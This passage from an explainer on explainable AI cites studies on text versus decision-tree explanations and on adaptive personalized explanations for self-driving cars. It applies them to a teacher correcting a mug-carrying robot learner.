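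The best format also depends on what people need the explanation for. In another self-driving study, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), people rated text as more usable than a decision tree, but the tree was more useful for predicting the car's behaviour. A teacher might likewise prefer a sentence about her mug robot but need a fuller display to predict its route.

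Letting the teacher choose the format is therefore risky. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) tested a car that adapted its explanations to both people's preferences and their performance. Participants identified wrong suggestions significantly more often than when the car followed their preferences alone or didn't adapt at all. A robot learner could similarly try several formats early on and check which ones lead its teacher to correct the right thing.
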